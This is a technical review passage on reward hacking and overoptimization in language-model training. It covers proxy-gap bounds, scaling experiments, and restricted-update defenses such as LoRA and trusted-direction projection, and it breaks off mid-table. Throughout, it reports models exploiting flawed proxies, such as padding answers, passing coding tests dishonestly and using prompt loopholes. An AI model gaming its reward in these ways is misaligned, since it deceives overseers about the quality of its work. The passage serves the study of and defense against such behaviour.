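Best-of-*n* is also a one-parameter family, indexed by *n*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* predicts how true reward changes with *n* from the two ends of the proxy's scale. True reward rises and then falls if higher-scoring answers are better at the bottom of the scale but worse at the top. The paper's theorem that true reward changes direction at most once is too broad, however, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy score is in the top 0.0001%, or in the top 1% but not the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Average true reward is then about 0.01 with one draw, 0.91 with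 1,000, 0.10 with 100,000 and 1.00 with 10 million. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-*n* if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

With two or more parameters, strict unhackability becomes very unlikely. At any setting of the parameters, the proxy and the true reward each have a gradient, the direction in which that reward rises fastest. If the two gradients don't point exactly the same way, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. With 13 parameters, strict unhackability would therefore require the gradients to line up at every setting. A single parameter can only go up or down, so the two rewards may well agree over a useful range.

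But the definition counts every reversal, however small, even between policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. To judge a restriction, we also need to know how large the harm can be.

### How large the proxy's error can get

Wahi measures the error by the proxy gap, $g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$, the amount by which the proxy overestimates a policy. A large gap can be harmless. For example, a proxy that adds 0.3 to every answer's true reward has a gap of 0.3 everywhere but still ranks policies perfectly. The change in the gap from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is therefore often more informative.

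As shown earlier, a policy class contained in another has a worst-case gap no larger than that of the class containing it. This is the only result that favors smaller classes unconditionally. The gap may stay the same, however, because the worst policy in the larger class may also be in the smaller one.

**Distance.** Suppose the proxy's error on individual answers always lies in an interval of width $M$. Then

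$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \;\le\; M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{2}}.$$

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. The proof first uses the fact that the average of a quantity with range $M$ can differ between the policies by at most $M$ times this distance. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, which limits the distance to at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

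With $M = 1$, keeping the added gap below 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.02. At a divergence of 2, the bound reaches $M$ and is useless, because the gap can never change by more than $M$.

The bound also holds only if $M$ is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when $M$ is infinite, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward with very little KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy earns a proxy reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for every large $t$. Raising that probability to $10/t$ adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is about 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00015 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the starting probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the KL divergence would stay near 10.

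Kwa and colleagues looked for such extreme scores in two open reward models and found mostly well-behaved distributions. They also searched for token strings that the larger model scored highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL and raise average reward by only about 0.02. The problem does not arise when rewards are confined to a fixed range, such as pass or fail on a test.

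**Best-of-*n*.** Limiting the number of draws also limits distance, and the formula given earlier for that limit has a short derivation. If every answer is so rare that no two draws coincide, only an answer's rank matters. Let $v$ be the fraction of answers that score below the chosen one. Under the starting policy $v$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-*n* its density is $nv^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

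$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log v] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though researchers often used it as if it were exact. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is much less than 1. Inserting it into the distance bound limits the added gap to $0.31M$ for two draws and $0.78M$ for eight, but the bound is useless from 20 draws on.

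**A policy class that reaches farther from the starting policy can have a smaller maximum error.** A bound on distance limits the error but doesn't determine which of two classes has the larger one. Wahi's earlier example with three worthless answers shows this if each of its two policies is paired with the uniform starting policy to form a class. One class reaches about 20 times as far in KL as the other, but only by moving probability away from the overrated answer, so its largest gap between proxy and true reward is the 0.33 it had at the start. The class that stays closer has a largest gap of 0.40. True reward is 0 throughout, so the example shows a difference in the proxy's error, not a decline in quality.

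### Five answers under two proxies

Wahi's five-answer example adds a true reward that can fall and compares two flawed proxies. Proxy A, introduced earlier with best-of-*n*, overrates the rare answers *d* and *e*. Proxy B overrates *a*, a worthless answer that the starting policy gives half the time.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Feature $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
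| *a* | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 |
| *b* | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| *c* | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| *d* | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| *e* | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

Policies in the restricted family differ only in one parameter, $t$. Each policy multiplies every answer's starting probability by $e^{tf}$, then rescales the total to 1. Positive values of $t$ favor *c*, *d* and *e*, and negative values favor *a*. Wahi limits $t$ to between −2 and 2 and picks the value that gives the highest proxy reward. That value is $t = 2$ under proxy A and $t = -2$ under proxy B.

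For comparison, a flexible optimizer can choose any probabilities for the five answers. Its policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\lambda \hat{R}}$, where $\hat{R}$ is the answer's proxy reward and a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker KL penalty. The table gives Wahi's results and further values calculated from the same numbers. The row for equal proxy reward uses the $\lambda$ at which the flexible policy gets the same proxy reward as the restricted one.

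| Policy | Proxy A | True reward under A | Proxy B | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Restricted family | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Flexible, equal proxy reward | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Flexible, $\lambda$ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Under proxy A, the restriction appears to work. True reward nearly doubles to 0.60, whereas flexible optimization with a weak penalty ends at 0.40 and best-of-*n* with many draws falls to 0.10. Under proxy B, the same family with the same limit ends at a true reward of 0.04, far below the starting policy. The restricted policy moves less under proxy B, with a KL divergence of 0.44 versus 1.22 under proxy A.

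The nesting result holds under both proxies, but it is much more helpful under proxy A. The largest gap among all possible policies is 0.90 under either proxy. Within the restricted family, it is about 0.19 under proxy A and 0.83 under proxy B.

Even under proxy A, the protection comes from the limit on $t$. If $t$ could rise to 4, true reward would fall to 0.40, and at 6 it would be 0.22. A one-parameter update with no limit on its magnitude could therefore go most of the way to the exploit.

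At equal proxy reward, the flexible policy has the higher true reward under both proxies (0.67 against 0.60, and 0.19 against 0.04), because it can favor *c*, which both proxies score highly. The restricted family can't raise *c* without raising *d* and *e* even faster, and it can't raise *a* without lowering *c*. The restricted family's advantage under proxy A comes entirely from stopping at a lower proxy reward, which early stopping or a stronger KL penalty would also achieve.

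Wahi chose these distributions and calculated the results from them, without testing language models. Real prompts and weight updates may not shift probabilities in this way. But the example does show that a small policy class can be unsafe, depending on the proxy's flaw.

### When the exploit lies outside the class

The defense works when the small policy class contains the useful change but not the exploit. The limited family meets this condition fairly well for proxy A, since it can make *c* the most common answer but can't concentrate on *e*. It doesn't meet the condition for proxy B, because it includes the exploit.

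Excluding the exploit is not enough on its own, because the proxy must also favor the useful change among the policies that remain. If $t$ could take only positive values, the family could no longer move toward *a*. But every positive value lowers proxy B, so the optimizer would leave the policy where it started, with a true reward of 0.31, even though the class would still contain a policy with a true reward of 0.60.

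The exploit's initial probability matters for the optimizer as well as for the policy class. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. It proves that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect the policy for a limited time. The probability threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

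Their equations also show how a restriction can make an exploit easier to reach. Training on one answer also affects other answers with similar features. A policy with a separate parameter for every answer could raise *c* alone, but in a family with a single feature, rewarding *c* also raises *d* and *e*. The same could happen in a language model if changing its few trainable parameters made answers both more thorough and more padded.

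The best theoretical argument that fewer parameters should help assumes that exploits have no such structure. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained one model to translate planning tasks into a formal language, judge the translations and repair them. A solver program then searched for a plan. The model could exploit the reward by writing an easier task than the one described.

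To analyze such hacking, Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the gradient of correctness from the gradient of the reward. The result is the hacking gradient, the direction in which reward rises fastest without a matching rise in correctness. For a small step of fixed length, the largest possible hacking gain is proportional to the length of this gradient. If its $P$ components are independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, that length is about $\sigma\sqrt{P}$. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue for sharing parameters between the three roles, so that few parameters can change the translator without also affecting the judge or the repairer.

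If the formula is applied to update size, the largest first-step hacking gain would be about 24,000 times smaller with 13 parameters than with 7.6 billion. But if the gradient of correctness were spread just as randomly, useful learning would shrink by the same factor, and the restriction would only slow training. The formula also assumes a fixed step length, but an optimizer with few parameters can take longer steps.

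Morris and colleagues improved a model's math performance by training only 13 parameters. This suggests that useful changes are not spread evenly over the weights, and that a few well-placed directions can produce a large gain. The defense works only if exploits are harder to reach through those directions than useful behavior is, and the random-gradient model gives no reason to expect that.

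## Scaling experiments on model size and distance from the starting model

Theory doesn't settle how far a policy can move from the starting model before true reward starts to fall, or whether a larger model reaches that point sooner. Researchers have studied both by training many policies against flawed rewards, varying model size or the strength of the KL penalty. Most found that true reward rises and then falls as distance increases, but their results on model size conflict.

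### How true reward changes with distance

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 noise-free comparisons. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and count gold reward from the starting policy's level. Two formulas fit the results:

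$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly gold reward rises at first, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results up to *n* = 1,000, then ran *n* up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well.

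With a better proxy, the policy can move further from the starting model before true reward starts to fall, so a distance that is safe with one reward model can be harmful with another. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fit every proxy size, while $b$ shrank as the proxy grew. If $a = 1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak in true reward from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and make it about a third higher.

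Gao and colleagues also tried limiting distance directly, with a KL penalty. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, but gold reward at any given KL stayed the same, so it did no more than early stopping would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, and a restriction on trainable parameters helps only by keeping KL low, a developer could get the same benefit by stopping sooner.

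Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. The models were trained on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In place of a gold reward, the paper used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

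This win rate followed the reinforcement learning formula above, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fit about as well, so the data can't distinguish between the two formulas. Many runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of their single pass through the data and then got worse, so overoptimization here didn't require repeated training on the same examples.

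Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that never appear in the comparisons. Suppose a model starts with three equally likely answers, and annotators compare only the first two, preferring each of them once. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio between those two answers' probabilities. A policy that splits its probability equally between the first two answers has the same loss as one that almost always gives the third and splits the remaining probability equally between the first two. A smaller policy class might exclude the second policy, but the comparisons give no reason to expect it to.

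Moving further from the starting model can improve a policy, at least within the length of a typical experiment. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write short stories with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and a judge model picks the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold model compared the results and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The policy peaked at 357 points with the strongest of five KL penalties and at 1,122 with the weakest, a lead that implies winning about 99% of comparisons. A tight limit on distance would have prevented most of this measured improvement.

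Some of that improvement may not be real. The gold model was trained on votes on human-written stories, so its scores may be unreliable for text from trained policies. In another run by Raychev and colleagues that received high gold scores, 94% of the policy's best-rated outputs began with the same line. The gold reward in such experiments is itself a proxy, so they don't detect overoptimization when both models score outputs too highly.

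### Larger policies under the same reward model

Gao and colleagues expected larger policies to exploit a reward model faster. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance from the starting model for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results. The larger policy also moved away from its starting model more slowly, with a lower KL after the same number of training steps.

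They suggest that this type of training only reweights what the starting policy already does. A larger policy would therefore begin with a better model of good answers but apply no more pressure to the reward model. They acknowledge that they may have missed a trend because they tested only two sizes.

They also warn that their result on how much data a reward model needs contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of their setup. In that result, reward models of every size stayed close to chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons, and larger models did not need much less data to improve. The warning does not cover their results on policy size.

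### Small networks trained from scratch

The best-known opposing evidence comes from simulated control tasks. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments: a road network with some self-driving cars, a city government's COVID-19 response, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained networks of different widths and depths on each, varying the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

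| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower true reward? | Was the drop abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | |
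| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The traffic proxy based on average speed gives the clearest example. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the highway by briefly slowing the cars around it. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop the car on the ramp instead. Average speed rose because the highway cars far outnumbered those on the ramp, but the average commute got longer because passengers were stuck on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition, and this one was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

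In the COVID-19 environment, larger networks imposed restrictions before infections became visible. This kept hospital use and overall restrictions low, but did political damage that the proxy did not measure. Whether the insulin result is a failure depends more on how one defines the goal. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved on emergency care. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they defined the true reward by cost, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money.

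Increasing model size did no harm with four of the nine proxy rewards. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, which raised both rewards because the plane survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

Three further experiments varied something other than network size:

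- **Training time.** In Riverraid, a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight first raised true reward and then lowered it as training continued. The same kind of flaw did no harm when only the network grew.
- **Action resolution.** In traffic, Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left proxy reward about the same but lowered true reward.
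- **Observation noise.** In the COVID-19 environment, more testing gave the policy a more accurate picture of infections. Proxy reward barely changed, and true reward fell slightly.

A limit on parameters would not have touched any of these three causes.

The size results offer some support for restriction. Because these networks start from random weights, their size equals their number of trainable parameters. For the speed proxy, Pan and colleagues chose a network with a single hidden layer of four units as their example of acceptable behavior when testing methods for detecting bad policies. Even a network that small could learn to merge. Of the 23 networks they could classify clearly on this task, 7 behaved unacceptably.

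### Evidence from larger language models

Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite pattern with DPO when they compared Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At the same penalty strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther from its starting model in KL, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization, and under IPO it showed little or none.

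Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in implicit reward length alone could explain across the summaries each trained model wrote. DPO treats the logarithm of how much more probable training made a summary as its implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger two, and at every size it explained more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity, whether from its size or its KL budget, relies on the simplest features that predict the reward.

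This would weaken the case for the defense, because a restriction could make a policy depend more on crude rules such as "write more." The evidence is indirect, though. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it would have some relationship with length even without a preference for long answers. Length also wasn't the only exploit, since overoptimization continued and may have become worse when Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective.

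Reinforcement learning against a checklist gave a result closer to that of Gao and colleagues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met, they measured the share that three stronger models all rejected, repeating this every 25 steps. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). With a stronger checker, the share for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, so the quality of the checker mattered far more than the size of the policy.

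Raychev and colleagues found that the effect of policy size depended on the judge. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned first. With the immediate judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked highest but earliest, at about step 130, and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460.

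In a related comparison, the gold score of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501 points between steps 320 and 460, while the judge's rating of it kept rising. With that gap, the step-320 version would be expected to win about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 version. But each curve comes from a single run, and Raychev and colleagues do not claim that extra policy capacity caused the earlier peaks.

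Other work from 2026 is also divided. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, though even the best setup, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents and found that more capable ones had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, visible hacking in a coding environment appeared only above a certain model size. At that size, models also first showed a measurable ability, when questioned directly, to predict what the flawed evaluator would accept.

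### Why the results on size conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study held equal. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL, Raychev and colleagues at the same training step, and Rafailov and colleagues mostly at the same penalty strength. A policy that learns faster will peak at an earlier step even if it doesn't exploit the reward more at a given proxy score. Likewise, a small model that moves farther under the same penalty will look more prone to overoptimization, partly because of the extra distance.

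The exploits also differ in how much skill they require. Imposing restrictions ahead of an outbreak takes planning that a very small network may not be able to learn, and cheating on a coding test requires some idea of how the test works, so exploits like these should become more common as models get larger. But a language model of almost any size can write a longer summary or touch on a topic without making the required point. A larger model has no advantage in exploits that easy, and it has more ways to raise the score legitimately. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of the studies tested it by varying the difficulty of the exploit.

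Restricting optimization might prevent an exploit that the model would have to acquire as a skill. But a small update to a language model starts from everything the full model can already do, so if the model can already perform the exploit, training only has to make it more frequent.

### How much distance the data can support

Since a better proxy allows a policy to move farther, the right limit on KL should depend on how much preference data the developer has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out this relationship in a simplified model. The true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of answers, and a policy uses their verdicts to choose an answer, staying within an average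 KL of $K$ from a starting policy that has no information about the rewards. Its expected gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The two limits have separate causes. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gives the mean reward in expectation. Even a policy that knew the exact rewards of all the compared answers could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. The limit from $K$ has the same form because picking the best of $n$ answers produces a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$.

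Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this upper bound by comparing every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives their full ranking. For large datasets, the gain from using that ranking is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound. The same holds for noisy labels, although noise can make the guarantee much weaker when data are scarce.

The bound resembles the earlier square-root bound on the proxy's error, but limits the true reward a policy can gain. The table applies it with $p$ = 1%. The second column gives the KL at which the two limits are equal. Beyond that KL, extra distance cannot raise the bound.

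| Comparisons | Largest useful KL | Best-of-*n* with that KL | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | *n* ≈ 56 | 2.5$\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | *n* ≈ 550 | 3.3$\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | *n* ≈ 5,400 | 3.9$\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | *n* ≈ 54,000 | 4.5$\sigma$ |

With 1,000 comparisons, capping the KL at 3 leaves the bound almost unchanged, and moving farther only gives the policy more room to follow the proxy's errors. With a million comparisons, the same cap could give up more than 40% of the possible gain. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to the useful distance, and if a developer has already capped the KL below that distance, more data won't raise the bound.

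The formula describes the best possible policy, so its curve levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down. It also assumes that the labels reflect true reward, apart from random noise, so it doesn't apply when annotators consistently prefer flattery.

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the *n* at which best-of-*n* gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit these peaks with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A line in $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fit much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The results therefore strongly support slow growth with data, but give weaker support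 for the exact formula.

The fits remained good when random noise reversed about a third of the labels and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-*n* with a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. One limitation is that they enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the variety of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons. They also trained no policies, so the experiments do not show whether gradient-based training, with or without a limit on parameters, follows the same law.

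### Model size and trainable parameters

None of these studies kept the model fixed and limited how many of its parameters training could change. A larger language model has more weights to train, but it also starts out with different abilities. The 6-billion-parameter policy, for example, had a higher initial gold reward. Comparing two model sizes therefore cannot separate the effect of having more trainable weights from the effect of starting with different abilities.

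This makes it risky to apply the size results to small updates. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's poor results don't imply that a rank-1 update to the 6.9-billion-parameter model would do badly, since the larger model would keep the abilities it already has. Similarly, the four-unit traffic network's good behavior doesn't imply that a 13-number update to a language model would be safe. The traffic network was probably too small to represent the exploit, but the language model may already be able to carry one out.

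The results on distance carry over more easily to training with frozen parameters, because every trained policy has some KL divergence from its starting point. But Gao and colleagues found proxy reward more useful than KL for comparing methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning gave similar curves, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. Experiments that vary LoRA rank within a single model can compare small and large updates in the same way.

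## Experiments that limit the rank of the weight update

Varying the rank of a LoRA update varies how much training can change a model, without affecting the abilities the model starts with. The policies reachable at one rank include all those reachable at lower ranks, and the largest class contains the policies that full training can reach. These properties make varying the rank a good way to test the defense. But most experiments so far changed something else along with the rank, or didn't measure both proxy reward and true reward.

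### LoRA without a KL penalty

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) provided an early hint that LoRA might act as a defense. They trained LLaMA 7B with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers so that only about 0.2% of the parameters could change. The reward model came from AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for RLHF research. A pool of language models then compared the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

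| Training | Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | | 37.0% |
| Full reinforcement learning (AlpacaFarm's released model) | Clamped KL | 46.7% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Clamped KL | 47.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Ordinary KL | 46.7% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | None | 48.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 49.8% |

The clamped penalty sets negative estimates of KL to zero. Removing the penalty did no harm. Sun and colleagues hypothesized that LoRA regularizes the policy by itself because it keeps most of the weights fixed.

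The result could also mean that training this short never needed a penalty. The LoRA results come from step 100, about when the win rates leveled off, and Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have. Telling the two explanations apart would require removing the penalty from full-parameter training too and checking whether the win rate drops. Sun and colleagues call that run critical to their hypothesis but lacked the hardware for it. They also don't plot win rate against proxy reward, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA delayed the point where the two diverge.

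Two other results weaken the hypothesis. The best LoRA policy still had a penalty, based on a different measure of divergence. At the same rank, the scale of the update also mattered far more than the clamped penalty. Lowering LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ from 64 to 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points, whereas removing the penalty changed it by 0.7.

### Rank and answer length in DPO

DPO tends to make answers longer, so answer length is a rough sign of overoptimization. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared full DPO to LoRA at ranks 4 and 16. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, weighted to discount long answers, with average answer length in parentheses. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger pull toward the starting model.

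| Training | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 10.2% (1,347) | 14.8% (1,591) | 10.8% (1,144) | 20.9% (1,060) |
| Full, $\beta$ = 0.3 | 9.3% (1,194) | 13.8% (1,390) | 8.0% (1,005) | 17.2% (942) |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.0% (962) | 16.0% (920) | 10.5% (1,012) | 12.1% (969) |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 10.0% (983) | 17.7% (996) | 10.0% (1,000) | 13.4% (992) |

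Low rank looks like a good defense for Mistral. Answers are much shorter than after full training, and win rates are about the same or higher. A stronger KL penalty gives longer answers and lower win rates than low rank does. For Llama 3, though, LoRA reduces the win rate on MT-Bench by more than a third.

The Mistral result also depends on how one corrects for length. A later paper, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), adds AlpacaEval's own length-controlled win rate, which on Mistral is 6.2% for LoRA and 9.7% for full DPO. Neither paper reports how closely the LoRA policies fit the preference data, so those policies may have produced shorter answers simply because they had learned less.

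Both papers propose an alternative called RoPO (weights-rotated preference optimization). It treats each column of a weight matrix as a separate vector. Yang and colleagues observed that full DPO crowds these vectors into similar directions, and they blame this for long, repetitive answers. RoPO rotates all the columns together and rescales their lengths:

$$W' = m \cdot R\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert_c}.$$

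Here $\lVert W \rVert_c$ contains the original column lengths, $m$ contains the trained ones, and $R$ is a trained rotation. The angles between columns stay the same. The 2025 version of RoPO trains 0.015% of the parameters, or about a million in a 7-billion-parameter model. That is fewer than rank-1 LoRA trains across all layers, but the update isn't low-rank, because a rotation can change a matrix in every direction at once.

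On MT-Bench with Mistral, RoPO won 24.0% of comparisons with an average length of 970. LoRA won 16.0% at a similar length, which suggests that the rotation constraint matters more than the small number of parameters. In a run with Llama 3, RoPO also ranked preference pairs about as accurately as full DPO. The proxy in DPO is agreement with recorded preferences, so this is close to a comparison at equal proxy reward. However, ranking accuracy measures only which answer the policy favors, so two policies with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how far they shift the answers' probabilities.

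Yang and colleagues report different gains in two versions of their abstract. In the conference record, they claim up to 3.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.2 to 7.5 points over the best baseline on MT-Bench. In the paper itself, they claim 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 to 4.0 points on MT-Bench, which match the paper's tables. On MT-Bench, RoPO scores 24.0 with Mistral, against 22.1 for the best competing method, and 22.4 against 18.4 with Llama 2 13B. Without three of the competitors, WPO, SamPO and LD-DPO, those leads would be 6.7 and 7.4 points, and the largest lead on AlpacaEval 2 would be 3.3. Yang and colleagues therefore probably wrote the conference record's abstract before adding those three methods.

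### Restricting updates to trusted directions

RoPO restricts the form of the update without using any information about which changes are good. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the update to directions that a model follows when it learns from clean data. Their method, trusted-direction projection, has three steps:

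1. They train the model briefly on clean examples by supervised learning and record the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W_{\text{clean}}$.
2. They apply singular value decomposition to that change and keep its $K$ strongest output directions $u_1, \ldots, u_K$, with strengths $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_K$.
3. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient $G$ with its component along those directions:

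$$G' = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \cdots + \sigma_K}\, u_i u_i^{\top} G.$$

The input side of the update is unconstrained. At $K = 1$, each matrix can change by $u_1$ times any row vector, so the update is a special case of rank-1 LoRA with one of its two matrices fixed in advance. If the method covers every matrix in the layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the update has about 840,000 free parameters at rank 1 and 8.4 million at rank 10. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, could push the update somewhat outside the trusted directions.

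Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 math problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They measured true reward on 1,498 other problems with the loophole removed. Their two baselines were gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization, which favors solutions that are robust to small changes in the weights.

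| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
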